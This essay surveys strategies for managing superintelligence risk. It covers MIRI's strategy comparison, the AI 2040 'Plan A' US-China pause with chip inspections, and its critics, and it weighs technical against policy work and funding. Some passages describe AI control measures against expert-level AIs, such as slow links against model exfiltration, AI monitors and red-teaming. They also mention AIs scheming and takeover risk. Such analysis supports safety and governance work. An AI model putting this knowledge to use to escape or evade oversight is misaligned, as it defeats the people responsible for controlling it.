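| Light-Touch | Leave companies mostly free, as they do today | Companies solve alignment while they race, and nobody uses AI to do enormous harm |
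| US National Project | The United States races to superintelligence and takes control of AI development worldwide | It stays ahead, keeps its models from thieves, aligns them before its lead runs out, avoids a war and doesn't abuse its power |
| Threat of Sabotage | Countries deter each other from racing by threatening to sabotage AI projects | They can see each other's progress, agree on what goes too far, and carry out sabotage without starting a war |
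| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development, and use them | Rivals agree, can detect cheating, and keep the agreement for long enough |

Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, think every strategy except Off Switch and Halt carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. That judgement depends a good deal on how hard alignment is, since a national project with a year's lead could spend six months on careful work but not thirty years. The off switch is the least controversial part of their preferred strategy, because governments that disagree about the danger could build it together and decide later whether to use it.

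### Plan A

The fullest description of a good response is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, written by a team led by Kokotajlo and published in July 2026. *AI 2040* calls its proposal Plan A, a name Greenblatt had used for an earlier outline, and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

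In the story, an American president sees in 2028 or 2029 that AI is getting out of control, but fears that China will overtake the United States if American companies slow down alone. The president offers China a joint deal. According to Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the authors think China would plausibly accept, because its leaders have similar fears and, since they are losing the race, an enforced tie would suit them. Alexander, who reviewed *Inadequate Equilibria*, wrote some of the plan but isn't one of its official authors.

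Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. They start with the chips that train AI. Few companies can design the best chips and few factories can make them, so inspectors can follow each new one to a licensed buyer. Most existing chips are in data centres the size of small cities, and inspectors can use sales records to find many of the others. By one estimate, the two governments could find 98.5 percent of them. All these chips go into licensed data centres, where each side's inspectors can see what the other is running.

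Some of the monitoring equipment doesn't exist yet, and Alexander says it would take one or two years to get ready. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo argues that monitoring is affordable, since the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion and monitoring would add at most about 1 percent to the price of a new data centre.

After a temporary halt, the two governments set a ceiling on how capable an AI may be. None of the laws and accords of 2026 sets one. From the early 2030s, both governments raise the ceiling at the same rate. Existing companies still train the models and sell them around the world, but they may not let AI rapidly improve itself. Most of the progress comes from adding chips, while regulators hold back new algorithms. Companies also have to publish how they train their models, but not the models themselves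 or customers' conversations. The subtitle of Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* states the main hope, that "we could learn what's scary and stop doing that".

In the mid-2030s the governments stop raising the limit on AI capability, at about the level of the best human experts. Safety then depends mainly on control, which means preventing an AI from doing harm even if it tries to. The data centres have such slow outside connections that copying a model out would take decades. Guards search people for memory sticks, AIs from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour, and testers keep trying to break the defences. These defences need to last only while billions of expert-level AIs work on alignment. The authors don't expect them to contain a superintelligence.

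Around 2040, if people are very sure the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs the final say over things like nuclear weapons, so that nobody can start a war or stage a coup. Human leaders still make policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards, but Alexander says this timing is only for the sake of the story, and that the AIs should have until 2100 if they need it.

The authors give something like Plan A a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent, close to Greenblatt's estimate for takeover. Kokotajlo recommends it because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

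### How hardness sets the length of the delay

The authors don't want to wait much longer than a decade, because they doubt the deal would last. Alexander points out that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. The authors also calculate that a cheat could use the hidden 1.5 percent of chips to reach superintelligence after somewhat more than ten years. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms keep improving, and eventually anyone with a few scattered supercomputers could train a dangerous AI without inspectors finding it.

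None of these limits depends on how hard alignment is. The authors think people can safely wait roughly a decade, which is enough only if careful work can solve alignment in that time. Kokotajlo thinks a decade probably wouldn't be enough for human researchers alone, but that a billion honest AIs, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, might plausibly finish in a few years.

Some invented numbers show how much this relies on the AIs. Suppose alignment would take human researchers 90 years, in line with MIRI's talk of multiple generations. Let *h* be the share of the work that still has to go at human speed, because people need to check it or an experiment can't be hurried. If AIs do the rest 100 times as fast, the whole job takes

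90*h* + 90(1 − *h*) ÷ 100 years

That is about 10 years if *h* is 10 percent and 28 years if it is 30 percent. Someone could therefore agree with MIRI that alignment is a problem for several generations and still think Plan A allows enough time. But if people have to check nearly everything because they can't trust the AIs, *h* is close to 1 and the delay has to be close to 90 years. Kokotajlo's plan lets the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, but the dangers of waiting would also continue.

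For people who expect to need longer, the same authors also outline Plan S, a long shutdown with no definite end, in less detail. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant takes Plan S to mean a delay of more than 25 years, and one of the authors says it is a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A.

MIRI has drafted an agreement for a shutdown. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that limits AI training runs to 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP). GPT-4, released in 2023, is usually estimated to have used about 20 times as many. Inspectors would track AI chips and check what they are used for. The agreement would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating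 harder to detect. People could keep using today's AI, and the limits would stay until development can proceed without the risk of catastrophe.

This draft avoids the danger of running billions of AIs that nobody fully trusts. But without their help, people under MIRI's limits would have to do most of the alignment research themselves, however long it took.

### Waiting for generations

Readers of the announcement argued with the authors about what people would do with such a long pause. One reader thought humanity might be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon, and wanted to use the time to make people more intelligent. Most decisions about superintelligence would be left to these more intelligent and, hopefully, wiser successors. An increase of three standard deviations, the figure they discussed, would make an average person more intelligent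 than over 99 percent of people today.

One author replied that such a change across the whole population would take at least about 40 years, even if everything moved extremely quickly, because most people would want to see the first enhanced children grow up before following. The author also doubted that cleverer people would be more careful, since many of those now racing to build superintelligence at Anthropic and OpenAI are very clever. The reader thought most enhanced people would want to stop those who raced.

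Another reader expected a long pause to help even without any special project. Europe has become much more democratic and peaceful since 1926, and the reader would feel much better about slowly restarting AI development if the great powers of 2126 got on as well as France and Germany do now. The hope is reasonable, but Europe also went through the Second World War in that time, and few AI treaties would survive a war like that.

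The same reader suggested that governments could reduce the danger if the pause collapsed by first destroying many of the existing chips, the factories that make them and the specialised machines inside those factories. Rebuilding everything would then take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to negotiate another pause. An author answered that this was plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but worried about a secret project with 100,000 chips, which would confer a much greater advantage in a world with no data centres than in one full of them. The reader replied that chips probably wear out after about five years, that spies would probably discover the project, and that governments serious enough to destroy their own machines would bomb it.

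### A much better algorithm

Every plan to count chips depends on dangerous AI needing a lot of them. One reader thought researchers would probably discover, and publish, an algorithm efficient enough to make an AI superhuman on modest hardware. Inspectors at the big data centres would then miss it. The reader wanted governments to restrict what AI researchers may publish, as the United States has long done for military uses of radar, and to let only people with security clearance learn the most advanced methods. Yudkowsky also called for secrecy in his six dimensions, but Plan A does nearly the opposite by making companies publish their research.

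Plan A's writers replied that the plan does try to slow work on algorithms, because a company that has to give away each discovery has less reason to pay for it, and regulators can forbid the most dangerous ones. They feared that limits on what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but were open to stricter rules given enough political support. One of them has since conceded on a podcast that most of the slowing has to come from regulation rather than openness. A commenter on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* defends the plan by arguing that sudden leaps in design that need little computing power seem to be rare.

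Another participant pointed out a problem with secrecy. If American and Chinese officials both knew of a very efficient algorithm, each government could run a superintelligence without the other noticing. The first reader didn't really dispute this, and put the chance of extinction within three years at 95 percent even if only those two governments had the algorithm. The benefit of secrecy was that it might delay the discovery.

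A rare discovery also matters more in a longer pause. If the chance of one were 2 percent each year, the chance of at least one would be 18 percent over 10 years and 64 percent over 50. A pause meant to last for generations therefore needs something like MIRI's ban on research, which might lower the yearly chance.

But ideas are much harder to police than chips. The reader who wanted to destroy the chip factories imagined an Indian company publishing a training method that seems only to make its AI smoother to use. An American regulator with 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because an undersea data centre was harming fish, hears complaints that the AI has also become cleverer. By the time the regulator has talked to its Indian counterpart, several companies have copied the method. Months later, signs emerge that the method makes AIs more likely to scheme, but the president is too busy to do much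 about it. The reader doubted that regulators working like this could slow progress in algorithms by more than half.

### If the deal breaks down

Adding chips during the pause makes a collapse more dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares it to building huge wooden structures to study a fire that is waiting outside the city. Under Plan A the world has about 100 times as much computing power by 2033 as in 2030, and about 100 times more again by 2040. The plan's authors estimate that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times as fast. It would therefore go

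5² = 25 times as fast in 2033, and 5⁴ = 625 times as fast in 2040

An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040.

The proposal addresses this problem by letting each side destroy the other's computing power. American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and their chips would stop working unless China kept sending them permission. Chinese data centres would be in Canada, under the same arrangement with the United States. If either side cheated, both would lose what they had built since the deal and be roughly back where they started.

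Forethought doubts that this would work. A country that cheated might finish before anyone noticed, or copy out its best model just before a strike. The other side might also decide not to strike, which keeps the peace under nuclear deterrence but here would let the cheating country win. By the late 2030s, a strike would also have to destroy robots and factories, in practice most of the physical economy on both sides. Governments that couldn't resist a chip company's lobbying over exports would face far more pressure here.

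How much this matters depends on how bad the outlook was without the deal. If an intelligence explosion in 2030 was 99 percent likely to kill everyone, a faster one could hardly be worse. If the danger was only 10 percent, a failed Plan A might leave the world much worse off than no plan. Forethought leans towards holding back chips first and letting algorithms improve slowly, because governments could easily add chips later but would be reluctant to destroy them. But AI built by adding chips is probably safer, since its reasoning is more likely to remain readable. Forethought isn't sure which approach is better, but still thinks the basic logic of Plan A is sound.

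*Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, makes a more hopeful argument. AI should get better at enforcing promises, and once lie detectors work well, a leader who refuses a test will need an excuse. But the deal would have to survive its first years without this help.

### Concentrated power and lost benefits

Any of these agreements would give officials great control over a technology that nearly everyone uses. Scher and colleagues accept that theirs carries some risk of authoritarian abuse and would mean losing the United States' lead and some of the benefits of AI. Plan A tries to limit the risk of abuse by having no single world regulator. Each country regulates its own companies, and several companies in several countries reach the same level, so customers can choose between them. Companies must also reveal which values they train into their models. Kokotajlo replies to critics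 that a race would concentrate power far more, perhaps in one to three companies.

A reader of AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that private companies would keep their role in the plan. If politicians came to believe superintelligence was this dangerous, they would have strong reasons to take over the companies building it, and voters who dislike those companies might approve. A takeover would remove much of the plan's protection against concentrated power.

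Delay can also lead to deaths. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that superintelligence would end death as soon as it arrived. Then a ten-year delay would lead to 600 million deaths, or 7.5 percent of the world's 8 billion people. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worth it if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 7.5 percentage points. Greenblatt expects Plan A to reduce the risk of takeover by 26 percentage points. A delay of a century would outlast almost everyone alive now, so it's very hard to justify without counting future generations.

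Plan A would give up less than this calculation suggests, because its expert-level AIs would already be curing diseases in the 2030s. At its fastest, the world economy in the scenario roughly doubles every year. Only 8 percent of Americans have paid work by 2036 or 2037, and everyone else lives very comfortably on a dividend from the AI economy. Alexander argues that people who want rapid progress should therefore like the plan. MIRI's draft wouldn't bring these benefits, because it stops AI well before expert level.

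### Does the plan assume away the problem?

Anyone who despairs of institutions will notice that Plan A needs very good ones, and Alexander says so openly. In the scenario, the United States makes only good decisions, while every other country behaves as it naturally would, including by trying to cheat. Plan A therefore doesn't claim that the United States will act this way, but tries to show that the rest of the world could plausibly go along if it did.

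Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a deal isn't acceptable just because both sides can verify it. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. If the United States kept its lead, Beijing would see the deal as a way of holding China down. Another critic asked why Xi and his inner circle would accept a plan that makes ordinary Chinese people rich but weakens their own hold on power. A defender of the plan answered that Xi and his circle would be in greater danger if the United States reached superintelligence first.

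Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He says Chinese developers rely heavily on American advances, so slowing American development would slow them down too. Regulation could then start before there is a treaty, though this wouldn't settle who gets to lead afterwards.

Alexander also defends the plan as a minimum standard. When a politician proposes a ban on data centres or a race with China, voters can ask where the proposal leads and whether that is at least as good as Plan A. The plan can serve this purpose even if nobody carries it out, but it isn't evidence that governments will respond adequately, which its own authors consider unlikely.

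The longer a pause has to last, the harder it is for governments to sustain. A deal that ran from 2029 to 2040 would have to survive about three American presidential terms. If each new administration had an 80 percent chance of keeping it, the chance of it lasting through all three would be 51 percent. For an 80-year pause, which would span 20 terms, the chance would be about 1 percent. Real agreements may do better than this, because each government that keeps one makes it more normal for the next to do so. But the harder alignment turns out to be, the longer both the United States and China will need competent governments.

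## What to work on if coordination is the bottleneck

People choosing a career or a charity need to know how much their own effort would change the outcome. They may be able to do a lot about the technical problem and almost nothing about coordination, even if coordination is the bigger problem. Failures by companies and governments may limit what technical progress can achieve, but that alone doesn't show that technical researchers should leave for policy work.

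### One more unit of effort

Suppose survival requires two things: researchers have to find a reliable alignment method in time, and developers have to use it. With invented numbers, say the first has a 60 percent chance and the second, if a method exists, 20 percent. The chance of survival is

0.6 × 0.2 = 12 percent

The developers are the bigger obstacle. Raising their figure by one percentage point adds 0.6 of a point to the chance of survival, while raising the researchers' figure by one point adds only 0.2.

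Now suppose a donor can give $10 million either to research, which would raise the researchers' chance by one percentage point, or to lobbying, which would raise the developers' chance by only a tenth of a point because the industry can afford far more lobbyists. The research would add 0.2 of a point to the chance of survival, and the lobbying would add 0.06. The donor should fund the research, even though the developers are the main reason to expect a catastrophe. Lobbying would be the better choice only if the same money could raise the developers' chance by more than a third of a point.

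The bottleneck argument is strongest when one of the chances is close to zero. For example, better research would add nothing if developers would never use any method.

Lintz (2022), in *Three Pillars for Avoiding AGI Catastrophe*, divides success into technical alignment, careful deployment decisions, and coordination among everyone able to deploy AGI. Lintz imagines that humanity needs 100 points in total. It could get roughly a third from each pillar, or 90 from one and 5 from each of the others. At least a few points must come from each pillar, since even a cheap and easy alignment method only helps if somebody adopts it.

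Each pillar has a minimum, so one that would otherwise fall short may be worth working on even if progress is slow and takes a lot of effort. If the points simply added up, there would be no bottleneck, and people should work wherever they can gain points with the least effort. Lintz admits that nobody knows where the minimums are, and wonders whether "50% success" on a pillar means anything.

Lintz's scenarios are useful because they show how specific the needed work can be. In one, a competition lawyer might have done more good than another hundred alignment researchers. The leading AI companies form a competent coalition, far ahead of everyone else, but the US government breaks it up under competition law. A former member then rushes out an unaligned AI for fear that another will do so first.

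### MIRI turns to policy

MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* put policy and public communication ahead of research. MIRI had changed direction before. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because he assumed that greater intelligence would bring better morals. He decided this was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. It started a new research programme in 2017, and by the end of 2020 Soares wrote that it had "largely failed".

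MIRI turned to policy because it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution to alignment in time. The public and politicians were also taking its warnings more seriously than it had expected. At a Senate forum in 2023, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking the guests for their probability of doom, while senators and their staff took notes. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI says it has become more hopeful, "relatively speaking", about an agreement between governments to halt frontier AI for a very long time.

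In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky said that Earth would never coordinate well enough to shut down progress in computing, and that given any remotely plausible level of coordination, "we have a technical problem". MIRI's later *2024 Communications Strategy* aims to persuade the major powers to take the similar step of ending frontier AI development worldwide.

Someone who strongly believes that alignment is technically hard may decide to work on coordination. If alignment needs 50 more years at the present pace and superintelligence is five years away, doubling the speed of research still leaves the field 20 years short, and only a delay could make up the difference.

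MIRI says that policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan it knows of is less likely to work. Politicians still listen, which is some encouragement, but these efforts have since had no real success. By December 2026, no government had limited how capable AI may be.

In a footnote to the statement, one person at MIRI disagreed with the new priorities. The dissenter thought MIRI was better suited to research than to campaigning. They expected more from solid technical evidence aimed at company leaders and governments' scientific advisers than from philosophical arguments aimed at the public. They also doubted that regulation would achieve much within one to three years. That doubt looks about right for the US federal government.

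A reader objected that MIRI would probably gain little political influence but discourage people from doing technical research. The first prediction may still prove correct. There is less evidence for the second, because the number of technical safety researchers kept growing, though nobody knows how fast it would have grown otherwise.

Another reader applied the marginal argument to MIRI. Yudkowsky and Soares think people should become more intelligent before they attempt alignment, so perhaps the next dollar should go to research on enhancing human intelligence rather than to a pause. The reader added that a pause might not last, so training researchers for this work should start now. Others answered that such research would take decades, while dangerous AI might be only a few years away. The point about training also applies to alignment research, because a five-year pause is much less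 useful if the field spends the first three years hiring.

MIRI still does some research. A member of its communications staff, replying to Roko (2024), described a new team for technical work on governance, some work in Washington, and much less alignment research than before. MIRI's draft treaty is an example of the governance work, and designing such a treaty requires people who understand how developers train AI.

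### Working with the companies as they are

Greenblatt (2025) recommends almost the opposite of MIRI's approach. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* describes futures with progressively less political will. Under Plan A, an international agreement gives people about ten years for safety work. Under Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years. Under Plan C, the leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months. Plan D is roughly today's world, and Plan E has almost no safety effort.

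He favours work on Plans C and D, which depend heavily on the staff and leaders of AI companies. He thinks people should mainly try to raise political will under Plan E, since there would be little safety work to improve.

This advice makes sense if Plan A is both unlikely and hard to bring about. On Greenblatt's 2026 figures, moving from Plan D to Plan A would cut the risk of takeover by 26 percentage points. A campaigner who made Plan A one point more likely, at Plan D's expense, would lower the total risk by 0.26 points. If Plan D has a 50 percent chance of happening, an engineer who reduced the risk under it from 45 to 44 percent would lower the total by 0.5 points. Very few people could do either alone, and someone with good contacts in Congress might find the campaigner's task easier.

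Karnofsky also wants people to work with companies. He told Wiblin that companies can get large safety benefits for a very small alignment tax, and that rivals will copy measures that cost them little. His example is a campaign for hens that Open Philanthropy funded. Many animal advocates had been handing out leaflets about veganism or hoping for a ban on factory farming, but the campaigners asked grocers and fast-food companies to promise to buy only cage-free eggs. According to Karnofsky, ten protesters could be enough to get a promise, because agreeing was cheap and the protests were bad publicity. He thinks companies have kept about half of these promises, perhaps more.

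Karnofsky thinks AI needs a great deal of preparatory work, like defining a cage-free standard that companies could afford, and he listed 39 projects he would like people to take on. He says it's much easier to change a company's behaviour than the law, because interest groups fight over every line of a law. But he accepts that cheap measures will improve the situation without making it good.

Half-kept promises are also worth more for hens than they might be for AI. If half the companies buy cage-free eggs, roughly half the hens benefit. If each of five AI developers has an even chance of keeping a safety promise, and they decide independently, the chance that all five keep it is

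0.5⁵ ≈ 3 percent

This is alarming if one careless developer can cause a catastrophe, but it matters less if careful developers can contain the damage, which Karnofsky expects when they hold most of the resources.

Holden Karnofsky's *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* recommends four kinds of work: alignment research, standards and monitoring, AI projects that are both successful and careful, and information security. He thought people worried about extinction were paying little attention to standards and security. Many of them also believed that building AI carefully did more harm than good, an objection that applies to his current employer, Anthropic. Standards need engineers as well as lawyers, and security helps a company keep its lead, so much of this work is neither purely research nor purely policy.

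### Research that helps people cooperate

Critch thinks technical researchers should also work on cooperation. He wants more research on what he calls multi/multi delegation, in which many people hand over tasks to many AI systems and still have to share control of the results. In the 2021 discussion of his Production Web essay, he complained that almost everyone trying to prevent extinction from AI was working on alignment instead.

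Critch said he wasn't telling anyone to stop working on alignment. Christiano replied that Critch had come close to doing so when he wrote that deep-thinking researchers shouldn't devote their extra effort to making alignment easier or cheaper. Christiano supported many ways of helping society cope with new technology, but he wouldn't put multi-agent reinforcement learning (training several AIs in a shared environment) or computational social choice (the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision) near the top of his list.

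Shah suggested that, for any one person, the choice between alignment and coordination matters less than which they find more interesting. Critch agreed enthusiastically. Shah later added that Critch had convinced him that settling which was better on the margin wasn't very important.

Their advice is sensible if the two kinds of work are of roughly similar value. If a year of good work on cooperation is worth one and a half times as much as a year on alignment, a mathematician who would get three times as much done on alignment would do twice as much good there. But the advice fails if one kind of work is nearly useless. Someone who agrees with MIRI might think a year of technical research is a hundred times less likely to matter than a year of policy work, and being three times better at it wouldn't make up for that.

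Funders have begun to pay for projects that combine technical work with coordination. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) describes a prize of $5 million to $20 million for AI companies that start inspecting each other's systems for security risks before deployment. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which offers the prize, works through an organisation whose two-person board includes Critch. The inspectors would need technical skill to find an escape route in a rival's systems, and the companies would have to trust each other enough to allow the inspections.

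### Research that alarms and research that reassures

Technical research can also create political will by showing that a danger is real. Lintz's example is a foolproof way to read an AI's mind. It might be worth 60 points as technical progress, and it would also make good deployment decisions almost automatic, because everyone could see whether an AI was aligned. Even an imperfect method could give clear warning signs and make it easier for developers to agree on limits.

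There is weaker evidence that experiments sway governments. MIRI attributes much of the change in opinion in 2023 to ChatGPT and to public statements by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning. None of these was a safety experiment. In 2026 Greenblatt helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Six companies signed the White House accord a month after the investigators reported. It's hard to say how much the investigation contributed to the accord, because the attack had already frightened people. But without technical experts, officials would have known much less about what the agents had done and why.

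Research can also make AI look safer than it is and so speed up deployment, as Wei Dai warns about work on visible problems. These effects can compete within a single project. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 40 percent if development continues and 10 percent if governments impose a long pause, which has a 20 percent chance of happening. The total risk is

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 40 = 34 percent

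A technical fix that lowers the risk if there is no pause from 40 to 38 percent reduces the total risk from 34 to 32.4 percent. An experiment that fixes nothing, but frightens officials enough to raise the chance of a pause to 25 percent, reduces the total almost as much, to 32.5 percent. If the fix also reassures officials, and the chance of a pause falls to 10 percent, the total rises to 35.2 percent, which is worse than having no fix. The fix lowers the total risk only if the chance of a pause stays above about 14 percent.

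Most technical projects probably have much less effect on governments than this. The danger is greater for work that a company can present as proof that its AI is safe. A researcher can reduce the danger by publishing a method's failures as prominently as its successes.

### Where the people and the money are

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025 and about 500 on non-technical work, including policy, governance and advocacy. The figures for 2022 were about 300 and 100, so the technical share fell from about 75 to 55 percent.

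Part of this change may come from better counting. A fivefold increase over three years is about 71 percent a year, but in the same analysis, non-technical work grew by an estimated 30 percent or so a year over the long run. The estimates are also based on team pages, LinkedIn and guesswork. One reader, who noticed that the counts for past years kept going up, suggested that the technical total might be too low by 50 to 100 percent. Others thought it missed many safety researchers at the big AI companies.

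The numbers still help with the marginal question. If doubling either group would do equal good, and the benefit of each extra person shrinks as the group grows, one more person is worth

600 ÷ 500 = 1.2

times as much outside technical research as in it. If there are really 900 to 1,200 technical researchers, and the other count is right, the ratio is between 1.8 and 2.4. That would be a modest advantage for governance, and an individual's talents could easily outweigh it.

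Money is harder to divide, because the largest funder doesn't publish a separate total for governance. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) says that the organisation, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. Its biggest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Coefficient Giving also recently set up a US policy team and expects each of the team's new grantmakers to give away tens of millions of dollars a year, according to its *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*.

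The table shows the six largest funders on Manifund's list. Its figures are often best guesses from public information.

| Funder | Expected giving in 2026 | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | Technical safety, security, policy and training |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | Safety of AI models, defences against biological and cyber attacks, effects on young people |
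| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million | Mostly projects it recommends to large donors |
| Macroscopic | $100 million | AI governance, along with some causes outside AI |
| Astralis Foundation | $100 million | Safety and governance in Europe and Asia, international cooperation |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64 million | Many small and medium projects, including ways to restrict AI |

The 13 funders on the list expect to give about $1.85 billion in total, with some money counted twice. They have about 140 staff for this work, or one for every $13 million. Coefficient Giving says staff time is its main constraint, and *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says the same of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars in the next several years. A recruitment notice like this would be expected to emphasise the shortage, but the ratio of money to staff supports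 the claim. Someone who could run a new organisation, or judge which ones deserve money, may therefore do more good by working than by donating.

In Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, the chief executive says that if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public, the new wealth could support around $40 billion of giving a year across all causes. He thinks donors should pay for technical expertise before governments are ready to regulate, partly because regulators could later hire the experts.

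A donor who owns part of an AI company has a conflict of interest over the laws that would govern it. Coefficient Giving has decided that, by default, it will give its stakes in AI and biosecurity companies to a malaria charity, so that its policy grants stay independent. The Astralis Foundation refuses money from the major AI companies and their employees. Tax law also limits how much lobbying American charities such as MIRI may do. A small donor who owns no AI company shares and is willing to give up the tax deduction can support political campaigns that many of the largest funders can't.
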